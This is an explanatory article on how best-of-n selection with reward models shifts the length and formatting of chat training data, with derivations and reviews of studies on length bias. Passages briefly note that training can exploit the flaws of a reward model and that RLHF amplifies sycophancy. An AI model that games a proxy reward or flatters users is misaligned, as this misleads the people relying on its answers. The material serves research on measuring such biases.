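# Style biases in chat training data selected by reward models

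## What does it mean to let a reward model choose a chat model's training answers?

A chat model is a language model (a network that continues text one fragment at a time) that developers have trained further to answer questions instead of just continuing the text. Much of this training is fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the network's weights to make similar answers more probable. People can write the examples, but that takes time and money, so developers often have a language model write many answers and keep only the best. They commonly choose these with a reward model, a second network trained on preference comparisons to give a prompt and answer a single score. The chat model then learns to imitate the length, headings and tone of the top-scoring answers as well as their content.

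### One prompt, from candidates to training data

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two answers to the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One, typical of an early language model, is a single plain sentence that advises keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding late caffeine, and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The other has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list of things to do tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits, a one-line rule to remember, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists.

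Suppose a developer wants this prompt in the training set. The procedure, close to the one that Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, sets out step by step, goes like this:

1. A teacher model samples n answers to the prompt, say eight, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The reward model scores each of the eight.
3. The developer keeps the answer with the highest score and throws the other seven away. This is best-of-n selection.
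4. The prompt and its surviving answer go into a file with the survivors from thousands of other prompts. That file is the distilled dataset.
5. The developer fine-tunes a student model on the file.

Distillation is training a student model on answers that a teacher model wrote. The teacher can be a different model, often a bigger one, or an earlier version of the student.

Step 5 uses the same objective as ordinary language-model training. For a prompt $x$ and a kept answer made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $a_1, \dots, a_T$, training changes the student's weights so as to reduce

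$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the student assigns to the next token. Every token of the answer enters this sum on the same terms. The mark that opens a bullet point gets one term, as does the word "caffeine", and nothing in the formula separates layout from substance.

The student isn't trained on the seven losing answers, so, as Patel points out, it gets no signal about what was wrong with them. It also gets no signal about how narrowly the runner-up lost. The method takes a lot of compute too, since ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts means generating a million answers to get 100,000 training examples.

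A bias can appear in the scores, the individual selections, the finished dataset, or the trained student, and a result about one doesn't automatically hold for the next. If a reward model gives extra credit for headings but none of the eight candidates has any, the extra credit doesn't affect the selection. A dataset may also be full of headings because the teacher often used them in its candidates, before any scoring took place.

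### How a reward model learns to score

The raw material is pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. Developers usually start from an existing language model and attach a small output layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. To get from preferences to numbers they use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the model puts the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

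$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$ over the labelled pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. This loss is about 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by a point and about 1.31 when it trails by a point, so training shifts the weights to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

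As Lambert notes, the formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Since both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, the training data don't determine how scores for a question about sleep compare with scores for a question about tax. This doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which only compares candidates for one prompt, but a study that pools scores across prompts to look for a correlation with length must account for it.

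The label also records only which answer won, not why. If the winning answers tend to be both more thorough and more heavily formatted, the network can lower its loss by responding to either trait. Patel gives a deliberately exaggerated example in which every answer in the comparison data is of high quality and only formatting separates winners from losers. The reward model can fit this data without learning that coherence matters, and may later give a high score to well-formatted nonsense. No measurements support this thought experiment, but it explains how a reward model can fit its training data well and still fail on answers unlike those in the data.

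The score is a proxy for quality, and a fairly loose one when comparing two individual answers. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, trained a reward model on 112,000 public comparisons, and it matched the recorded human choice on about 75% of held-out pairs. Some of the mismatches must come from noise in the labels, since people disagree about answers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of open models (models whose weights are public), shows that its reward models were most accurate when annotators had called one answer significantly better, and that accuracy fell as the two answers became more alike. Candidates for best-of-n selection all come from one model answering one prompt, so many of the comparisons that decide the outcome are presumably between similar answers, where the score is least reliable.

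Meta's developers knew the risk and quoted Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They compared their scores with those of a second reward model, trained on more varied data, and saw no divergence. They also had GPT-4 judge their trained models against ChatGPT. The win rate was lower than under their own reward model but still above 60%. These checks measure the models' overall performance, so they would miss a drift toward longer or more decorated answers if the second reward model and GPT-4 also scored such answers higher.

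### When a program can do the choosing

For some tasks, a developer can replace the reward model with a verifier, which passes or fails an answer by running a program, such as a unit test, or by comparing the answer with a known result. *B-STaR* (2024), a paper on training models to reason, describes the usual method, in which the developer samples several answers to each question and fine-tunes the model on those that reach the correct result. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) also uses "verifier" for learned reward models.

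If selection amounts to sampling until the check accepts, the training answers follow the teacher's own distribution, restricted to answers that pass. A question the teacher gets right one time in five takes five tries on average. The check does not rank answers that pass, so a developer may add rules for choosing among them. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models for weather reporting, keeps only answers with full verifier credit and at most two per question for each model, choosing first by fewer execution errors, then by fewer turns, then by shorter responses. Length still affects the choice, but as a written tie-break that anyone can read and change.

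The sleep prompt has no reference answer to match and no test to run, and its many good answers differ in what they include and whom they suit. In *LIBRA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) write that rule-based checks depend on a carefully annotated reference answer and an output format rigid enough for a program to extract the result. Everyday chat usually has neither a reference answer nor a rigid format.

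Even code can be hard to check automatically when it appears in a chat answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes running every solution in a large set of synthetic programming dialogues through a parser, a linter and unit tests, and keeping only the dialogues that passed every check. Llama 3's developers could not do this for ordinary chat answers containing code, because those mix prose with fragments that aren't expected to run, such as pseudo-code or edits to a few lines of a longer program. They used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade those answers for correctness and style instead. Automatic checks can still help select chat answers. For multilingual prompts, the developers first checked that answers were in the right language and script, then used the reward model to choose among them.

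### A short history of selection followed by fine-tuning

In April 2023 Dong and colleagues proposed RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to update the chat model directly, and at the time it typically required holding four networks in memory at once. RAFT samples a batch of answers, keeps the top-scored one for each prompt, fine-tunes the model on those, and repeats the process with the improved model. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model is far from perfect and that training can exploit its flaws. They consider it an advantage that the selected answers are kept in a dataset where developers can monitor them.

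Three months later, *Llama 2* described the use of the same idea, called rejection sampling fine-tuning, in a major chat model. For each prompt, the highest-scored sample became the "new gold standard", and Meta used only this method through four rounds of preference training. The developers plotted the best and median scores among up to 100 samples. As the number of samples grew, the best score kept rising while the median stayed flat. They interpreted the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the highest-scored sample. How much of that gain in score reflects better quality depends on the reward model.

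Meta sampled only from its largest model and fine-tuned the smaller ones on that model's selected answers, which is distillation in the strict teacher-and-student sense. It left further analysis of the effect to future work. The third-round model, trained only on samples from the second round, got worse at composing rhyming lines. The developers noticed this by reading outputs and reported that adding top samples from earlier rounds fixed it, but they gave no figures.

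*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) describes the same method, with the reward model picking the best of typically 10 to 30 samples per prompt. In later rounds, the developers added instructions during sampling to steer tone, style and formatting. They also used reward scores to filter the finished data for quality, but those scores often disagreed with ratings from Llama 3 itself. By then, *OpenRLHF* (2024), an open training framework, included fine-tuning on the highest-scored sample.

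There is less evidence that chat models were trained this way in 2025 and 2026. Patel teaches the method as a basic step on the way to reinforcement learning, and the September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook gives rejection sampling its own chapter. This shows that the method is standard knowledge, but not that any particular current chat model learned from answers chosen this way. Some recent projects deliberately avoid the step. When Zhou and colleagues needed general, non-reasoning examples to help train a judging model, they used answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 without any selection, to keep reward models out of the process. The style of such data comes from the model that wrote the answers.

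### When a feature counts as an artifact

Not every long or formatted winner is evidence of bias. The richer sleep answer includes advice on a fixed wake time, morning light and what to do when lying awake, all of which the plain one lacks, and a reader might well prefer it for that. Lambert argues that style affects how well people learn from an answer, and that getting style right is much of the point of preference training.

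A style artifact is a feature of form or manner that becomes more common through selection without a matching gain in quality. In an invented example, 40% of the candidate answers to a set of prompts have headings. When careful readers choose the best candidate for each prompt, 50% of their choices have headings, compared with 70% of the reward model's top picks. The reward model's selection has therefore raised the share by 30 points. The readers' judgment accounts for 10 of those points, and the other 20 are the artifact. Splitting the 30 points this way requires the readers' figure.

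Another way to study the same question is with a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer rewritten to differ mainly in one feature. If the reward model scores the full sleep advice as a plain paragraph and as a bulleted list, the difference in score comes mainly from the layout. Some of that difference is justified if readers find the list easier to use, so someone still has to check whether they do.

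Human preference is also an imperfect measure of quality. An annotator who skims may choose the longer answer because it looks thorough, and a reward model that reproduces this choice fits its training data but still favors length over substance. This preference for length is not an artifact if the standard is agreement with annotators, but it may be a large one if the standard is whether the answers are accurate or help people sleep better.

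## How does keeping the top-scored answer amplify a feature?

A reward model might favor longer answers only slightly, with the longer of two candidates winning 53 times in 100. Best-of-n selection amplifies this preference more than a single comparison would, because it keeps only the highest-scoring of n answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give an exact formula for the resulting shift in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They wanted to explain why chat models come to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, but the formula works for any feature that can be expressed as a number, such as token count or the presence of headings (1 if an answer has them, 0 if it doesn't).

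### The covariance identity

Take a single prompt $x$, and let the teacher draw n answers to it independently. Write $g(y)$ for the amount of the feature in answer $y$, and define the answer's reward quantile as

$$U(y) = P\big(r(x, y') \le r(x, y)\big),$$

where $y'$ is a fresh answer from the same teacher to the same prompt. An answer with $U = 0.9$ scores at least as high as 90% of what the teacher would write here. The identity is

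$$E_{\text{chosen}}[g] - E[g] = n \, \mathrm{Cov}\big(g, U^{n-1}\big).$$

The left side is the feature's average in the chosen answer minus its average in an ordinary one. The covariance on the right is taken over ordinary answers, before any selection. It is positive when answers with more of the feature also tend to have a larger $U^{n-1}$, which is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers.

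The proof is short:

1. Suppose the first candidate is $y$. It wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower. Each does so with probability $U(y)$, independently, so $y$ wins with probability $U(y)^{n-1}$.
2. Any of the n candidates could have been the winner, and they are interchangeable. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight of $nU^{n-1}$, which gives $E_{\text{chosen}}[g] = n\,E[g\,U^{n-1}]$.
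3. The new probabilities must still sum to one, so the weights average one and $E[U^{n-1}] = 1/n$.
4. Subtracting $E[g]$ gives $n\big(E[g\,U^{n-1}] - E[g]\,E[U^{n-1}]\big)$, and the bracket is the definition of the covariance.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) arrives at the same weight in the course of a different argument. Its values show how severe the selection is:

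| Reward quantile of the answer | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.8 | 34 |

Selection makes an answer more common if its weight is above one. The break-even point is around the 74th percentile with eight candidates and around the 94th with 64. An answer at the 90th percentile therefore becomes more common at n = 8 but is almost never selected at n = 64.

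In the earlier invented example, selection raised the share of answers with headings from 40% to 70%, so answers with headings must have had an average weight of 1.75 and plain answers one of 0.5.

$U$ depends only on the order of the scores, so the same candidates would win if every score were doubled or cubed. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps between scores matters too. Shapira and colleagues derive a parallel formula for training that maximizes reward while penalizing departure from the starting model, and in that formula the weight grows exponentially with the score.

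The identity describes selection for a given teacher and set of scores. Averaged over prompts, it gives the feature's expected mean in a distilled dataset, but it doesn't describe what a student learns from that dataset.

### What the proof assumes about ties

Step 1 counts candidates that score lower than $y$, while $U$ also counts those that score the same. The two are equal only if there are no ties, and Shapira and colleagues assume that the top-scoring candidate is unique with probability one.

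Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, analyze a model with finitely many possible answers, each with a different score. The best of $n$ draws is then $y$ with probability $F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$, where $F$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$ and $F^-$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Their simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. With four draws, the better output is chosen unless all four draws are the worse one, so its share rises from 1/2 to 15/16, a gain of about 0.44. The covariance formula would give a gain of 0.875, which is impossible because a share that starts at 1/2 can rise by at most 1/2.

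Ties of this kind come from drawing the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the usual continuous formula for how far best-of-n moves the output distribution stays accurate as long as $n^2\delta$ is far below one, where $\delta$ is an upper bound on the probability of any single answer. For n = 64, no answer should have a probability above about one in several hundred thousand. A few paragraphs of advice on sleep, sampled with some randomness, should easily meet this condition, but a one-word answer won't.

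Coarse scores also cause ties. A judge that grades from 1 to 5 will often give several of 64 candidates the top grade. A pass-or-fail check is the extreme case and has its own formula. If the developer breaks ties at random, replacing $nU^{n-1}$ with $(F^n - (F^-)^n)/(F - F^-)$ corrects the covariance identity by spreading the weight evenly over each group of tied answers. Reward models give real-valued scores, usually to several digits, so ties are unlikely among chat answers of ordinary length and the identity is safe to use as it stands.

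### The Gaussian special case

The identity is exact but hard to use by eye, because few people have a feeling for the covariance between length and the 63rd power of a quantile. It simplifies a great deal if, among the answers to one prompt, the score and the feature follow a joint normal distribution. Let $\rho$ be their within-prompt correlation and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the feature among candidates (the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model uses the same letter, but has no part here). Each answer's feature value then splits into two pieces,

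$$g = \text{average} + \rho\,\sigma z + \text{noise},$$

where $z$ is the score in standard units and the noise is unrelated to the score. Selection picks the largest $z$ and leaves the noise at zero on average. So

$$\text{shift} = \rho \times \sigma \times e_n,$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. It is about 1.03 for n = 4, 1.42 for n = 8, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64.

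Suppose the answers to a prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 80 tokens. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.10 (the 53-in-100 edge from the start of this section) and 64 candidates, the chosen answer is on average 0.10 × 80 × 2.34 ≈ 19 tokens longer than an ordinary one. With a correlation of 0.30 and 16 candidates, it is about 42 tokens longer. Nobody would notice 19 extra tokens in one answer, given a spread of 80. But averaging over 10,000 prompts reduces the sampling error to under one token, so the shift is clear in the dataset.

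The formula also converts a bias measured with counterfactual pairs, in points of score, into an effect on selection. Suppose that 40% of candidates have headings, that headings add half a point, and that scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of one point. To a first approximation, best-of-8 raises the share of answers with headings by 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1.42, or about 17 percentage points. If the scores vary twice as much for other reasons, the same half point produces only half the increase. Predicting the effect on selection from the score gap between two rewritten answers therefore requires comparing that gap with the spread of scores among real candidates.

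### What follows for selection

The identity bears out the earlier point about headings: if no candidate has any, or all do, the covariance is zero. For a yes-or-no feature that a proportion $p$ of candidates have, the shift is

$$n\,p(1-p)\Big(E[U^{n-1} \mid \text{feature}] - E[U^{n-1} \mid \text{no feature}]\Big).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the teacher uses the feature in half of its answers, and it is zero when the teacher never or always uses it. If the teacher already formats nearly every answer, choosing the top-scored one can add little more formatting.

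A small correlation shifts a feature more as n grows, but the shift grows slowly. Going from 4 candidates to 64 takes 16 times as much compute for generation and multiplies the shift by about 2.3. At the 10 to 30 samples per prompt typical for Llama 3, $e_n$ is about 1.54 to 2.04, so a correlation of 0.10 would shift a feature by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations.

Whatever the reward model, there is a limit to how much one round of selection can amplify a feature. Beirami and colleagues prove that the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the chosen answers and ordinary ones, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) converts bounds of this type into bounds on how far a feature's average can move. If the feature's tails are no heavier than a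 normal distribution's, the average can move by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation. At n = 64, that is about 2.5 standard deviations. If answer length has a standard deviation of 80 tokens, even a reward model that scored only length could add only about 200 tokens in one round.

If the score correlates positively with real quality within a prompt, the quality of the chosen answer also rises in proportion to $e_n$. In the Gaussian case, the ratio of the unwanted shift in the feature to the gain in quality is therefore the same with 64 candidates as with 4. A larger n can worsen this ratio only if the Gaussian assumption fails, most likely in the upper tail of the scores.

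### When the tail reverses the average

A correlation summarizes all the candidates, but selection at large n depends on the best few percent. Shapira and colleagues construct a reinforcement learning example in which the two give different results, and the same can happen with best-of-n. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a teacher's answers to a prompt have headings, and that those all score about 1. Of the plain answers, 95% score about 0 and 5% score about 3. Answers with headings have the higher average, 1 versus 0.15, but at large n the top-scored answer will almost always be a plain one.

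With four candidates, selection raises the share of answers with the feature from 50% to 85%. With 16 candidates the share is 67%, and with 64 it falls to 20%, because a set of 64 usually contains at least one of the excellent plain answers. The opposite can also happen. A few very high-scoring long answers can increase the length of the winners even though long answers score worse on average.

Average scores can also hide a difference in spread. If answers with and without headings have the same average score, but scores vary more among those with headings, the correlation is zero and the Gaussian formula predicts no shift. The top candidates will still come mostly from the answers with headings. Real scores do have uneven tails. The distributions that Shapira and colleagues plot for three sample prompts are skewed to different degrees. The Gaussian formula is good for a quick estimate of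 the effect's size, but running the selection and counting the chosen answers with the feature is a safer way to find its direction at large n.

### Within-prompt and pooled correlations

So far every correlation has been among answers to the same prompt. Published figures often mix answers to thousands of prompts into one calculation, which can give a very different number. The pooled covariance splits exactly into two terms,

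$$\mathrm{Cov}(g, r) = E_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(g, r \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\bar g_x, \bar r_x\big),$$

where $\bar g_x$ and $\bar r_x$ are the averages of the feature and the score for prompt $x$. The last term records whether prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores. Best-of-n never compares answers to different prompts, so this term has no influence on what it picks.

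In the following made-up table, three prompts have three candidates each, listed from shortest to longest.

| Prompt | Lengths (tokens) | Scores | Chosen length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Peru? | 20, 30, 40 | 2, 0, 1 | 20 | 30 |
| How can I improve my sleep quality? | 180, 200, 220 | 5, 3, 4 | 180 | 200 |
| Plan two weeks in Japan for me. | 450, 500, 550 | 8, 6, 7 | 450 | 500 |

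Over all nine answers, the correlation between length and score is 0.91. Within each prompt it is −0.5, and the shortest candidate always scores highest. A reader who saw only the pooled figure would expect this reward model to fill a dataset with long answers.

Subtracting 3 from every score in the second row and 6 from every score in the third does not change which answers are kept, but it lowers the pooled correlation from 0.91 to −0.06. As noted earlier, preference training does not determine such prompt-wide shifts, so part of a pooled correlation may reflect only arbitrary differences in score level between prompts.

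The gap between pooled and within-prompt correlations is large in practice. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model and scored them with five open reward models. On 512 general chat prompts, the pooled correlation between length and score averaged 0.316 in absolute value, while the within-prompt correlations ranged from −0.061 to +0.168 depending on the reward model. From the within-prompt correlations, the Gaussian formula predicts that best-of-64 would change length by between −0.14 and +0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.316 would predict a change of +0.74.

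Lamparth and colleagues also applied a published correction that fits a curve of score against length over the whole pool and subtracts it. The pooled figure fell to 0.037. Within prompts, three of the five correlations changed sign, and their average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The made-up table shows how this can happen. Its pooled trend is about 0.012 points per token, nearly all of it due to differences between prompts. Subtracting that trend from the answers about Japan penalizes the longest by 1.2 points relative to the shortest, which already had the highest score. The correlation for that prompt goes from −0.5 to about −0.8.

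*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots scores against lengths for 4,000 pooled outputs and finds a strong correlation. The plot can't show whether this comes from a preference for longer answers or from some prompts tending to get both long answers and high scores.

The pooled and within-prompt correlations can also be close. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 for 5,000 prompts with five candidates each. The longest candidate won for 30.8% of prompts, and chosen answers were 7.5% longer than rejected ones. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor. That seems fair, although the longest candidate would have won only 20% of the time if length were irrelevant. Under the Gaussian approximation, a 30.8% win rate corresponds to a within-prompt correlation a little under 0.3, so the pooled figure was probably close to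 it. The win rate and length gap are more useful than the correlation for understanding what went into the dataset, because they are calculated from the selections themselves.

Averaging the within-prompt correlations isn't enough either, because the shift depends on $\rho\sigma$ for each prompt. If one prompt has a correlation of +0.3 and a spread of 10 tokens, and another has a correlation of −0.1 and a spread of 150 tokens, the average correlation is +0.1. Best-of-16 would still shorten the chosen answers by about 11 tokens on average, because answer lengths vary far more for the second prompt.

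Pooled scores do matter when a developer filters across prompts, as Llama 3's developers did when they used reward scores to screen finished data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this kind of selection by keeping the top-scoring 30% of a pool of rated answers, then repeating the selection after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score. The subtraction preserved the order of answers within every prompt but changed between 23% and 50% of the selected answers, depending on which of six reward models did the scoring. The new selections were also worse by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, so on that data the score differences between prompts helped identify better answers. Such differences can also favor longer answers. With the scores in the table above, a filter that kept the top-scoring third of all nine answers would keep only the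 three plans for Japan, which average 500 tokens, whereas best-of-3 on the same scores gives an average of about 217.

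## Do open reward models still prefer longer answers?

In 2023, researchers who looked for a preference for length in reward models usually found one. *Loose lips sink ships* reported correlations between score and length for three reward models trained on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. The correlation was about 0.39 for the reward model built on the language model BLOOMZ, 0.27 for the one built on LLaMA and 0.18 for the one built on Alpaca. The other standard reference from that year is *A Long Way to Go* by Singhal and colleagues. Lamparth and colleagues cite it for the findings that scores correlate with length and that chat models trained on those scores become wordy.

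Even then, the correlation poorly predicted how much training would lengthen answers. In the reinforcement learning runs of *Loose lips sink ships*, the Alpaca chat model's answers grew by 34% on average, LLaMA's by 7% and BLOOMZ's by 2%, the reverse of the order of their correlations.

Since then, developers have started curating preference data so that length doesn't determine the label. Researchers have also replaced correlations over mixed sets of answers with tests that deliberately change length or compare many answers to the same prompt.

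### Two studies of newer reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. All four were trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork collection, about 80,000 comparisons from several public datasets. The study used 100 questions for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The questions for the first three are single English sentences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chat models. The sycophancy questions state an opinion, and the vagueness questions are about language-processing research.

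For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to have more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to have less. The test compares the two rewrites, so any traces of rewriting should appear in both. For length, the instructions were to make the answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. Three online workers voted on each pair, and the majority decided the result. For vagueness, three of the researchers voted instead because the questions needed expertise.

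Two measures come out of this. Write $y_i^+$ for the version with more of the feature, $y_i^-$ for the version with less, and $h_i$ for the human result (1 if the majority chose $y_i^+$, otherwise 0). Then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^+) > r(x_i, y_i^-)\big], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^+) > r(x_i, y_i^-)\big] - h_i\Big|.$$

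Skew is how often the reward model gives a higher score to the version with more of the feature. It should be compared with the human skew, the average of $h_i$, rather than 50%. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree. A reward model can match the human skew exactly and still be badly miscalibrated if it picks the longer version as often as people do but in different pairs.

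*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five other reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which succeeded the generation Bharadwaj and colleagues used. They share a training pipeline but start from different language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B), and the Llama version led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and also builds on Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAssistant built the fifth, an older model, on DeBERTa and made no special effort to remove a preference for length.

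Most of Fein and colleagues' tests use questions with known answers, in areas such as school math and general knowledge. These tests can show when a feature leads a reward model to choose a wrong answer, but they don't include readers' votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues have readers' votes, but mostly on questions with no single right answer.

### Lengthened answers to chat questions

The four reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people chose it in 33.7%. The human figure matches 30 of 89 pairs, the number left after dropping those with a tied or fully split vote. With so few pairs, the sampling error on 60.1% could be as much as ten points either way, so the models' preference for length is only just distinguishable from even odds. The 26-point gap between the models and the human voters is much clearer.

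Miscalibration can't be smaller than that gap. The averages that Bharadwaj and colleagues report for the other features imply that it is between about 26% and 44% for length. This measure depends on the human verdict being right for each pair, which is doubtful here because the reported agreement rate implies that the voters were unanimous on only 14 of the 89 pairs. Three voters choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous a quarter of the time, although the option to vote "tie" makes unanimity less likely. The comparison of skews is more reliable because it averages over all the pairs.

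It isn't clear where the reward models' preference for longer answers came from. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from their training data, human choices were related to length in much the same way as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version.

### Long right answers against shorter wrong ones

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). They then asked the same model to expand the correct solution to at least two or three times its length without changing the answer, which raised its average to 477 words. A reward model passes if it scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. If length doesn't affect its scores, it should pass equally often with the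 concise and verbose versions of the correct solution.

The first two columns of figures below give the pass rates. The other three give correlations between score and length from further tests in the same paper.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | RewardBench 2, pooled | Chat prompts, within-prompt | Math, within-prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | +0.168 | +0.297 |
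| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 | +0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | +0.134 | +0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | +0.088 | −0.024 |

DeBERTa couldn't tell the correct solution from the wrong one when the two were about equally long, so its jump to 83.7% comes from giving higher scores to longer text, not from assessing the math. All four newer reward models moved the other way. The AllenAI model changed most. It scored the wrong solution higher on 19% of problems when the correct one was concise, and on 44% when the correct one was verbose.

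Many readers would also mark down a 477-word solution to a school problem. Fein and colleagues allow reward models to take length into account, as long as verbosity alone doesn't make a wrong answer beat a right one. However, they describe checking the solutions before the expansion but not after it, so some of the drop may come from mistakes introduced during rewriting.

They suggest that curating the training data to remove the old preference for length went too far. That would explain why the newer models behave similarly in this test and differ from DeBERTa. But they also differ from DeBERTa in size and in the language model they start from, and nobody has tested the explanation by training the same reward model with and without the curation.

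### Why one reward model can look biased in both directions

The AllenAI model's results in the table differ but do not contradict each other. The model rewards length on RewardBench 2 (0.369), penalizes it slightly on chat prompts (−0.061) and strongly in the expanded math solutions, and is nearly neutral on ordinary math solutions (+0.030).

RewardBench 2 contains better and worse answers to prompts about safety, reasoning and general chat. Its pooled correlation is affected by differences between those prompts, which the within-prompt chat figures exclude.

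The answers themselves also matter. Lamparth and colleagues make this precise by defining a reward model's reliance on a set of features as

$$g(r; \mu) = \big(E_\mu[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1} E_\mu[\Phi\, r],$$

where $\Phi$ lists the features of an answer (say a constant, its length and its expressed confidence) and $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts and answers used in the test. The entries of $g$ are the coefficients of the best linear prediction of the score from the features. Since $\mu$ appears in both factors, the coefficient for length belongs to the reward model and the pool of answers jointly. Suppose a reward model's score rises with length up to 100 tokens and then stays level. On a pool of one-line replies the coefficient for length is clearly positive, and on a pool of essays it is zero.

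The two math tests are a real case of this. One includes solutions that another prompt stretched to nearly three times their natural length. The other uses 64 ordinary attempts per problem by a small Llama model, and the four newer reward models' scores for these are almost unrelated to length. Presumably few ordinary attempts are as padded as the stretched solutions, which show what would happen if a teacher model did write that way.

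Differences in training data also explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. The studies share no reward models, and the Skywork models in Fein and colleagues' study were trained on data from a later round of collection. The starting model matters as well, since three Skywork-V2 models trained through the same pipeline range from 0.267 to 0.465 on RewardBench 2.

### What the scores imply for best-of-64

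The chat column is the closest to the selection step that produces training data. It shows, for each reward model, the within-prompt correlations mentioned earlier, which average about 0.10 in magnitude. The prompts come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. Four of the five correlations are positive, so most of these reward models still tend to score longer answers higher, with AllenAI as the exception.

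If scores and lengths are roughly normal for each prompt, these small correlations mean that the longer of two random candidates scores higher about 55% of the time under DeBERTa, 54% under Skywork-Llama, 53% and 52% under the two Qwen versions, and 48% under AllenAI. These rates are compatible with the 60.1% that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for the older Skywork generation, because they deliberately made the answers in each pair differ in length, while two random candidates may differ by only a few words.

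The Gaussian formula predicts that keeping the best of 64 answers would make the chosen answers longer by 0.31 standard deviations with Skywork-Llama, 0.21 with Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and 0.15 with Skywork-Qwen-8B. The predictions use average correlations, so counting the words in the selected answers could give a different result.

On the math problems, Fein and colleagues counted how often the top-scored of 64 candidates was correct. DeBERTa, whose correlation was +0.297, picked a correct solution for 32.8% of problems, while the other four reward models did so for 66% to 72%. Length is probably only part of the reason, since DeBERTa was also at chance in the concise comparison.

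### The effect of length flattens out

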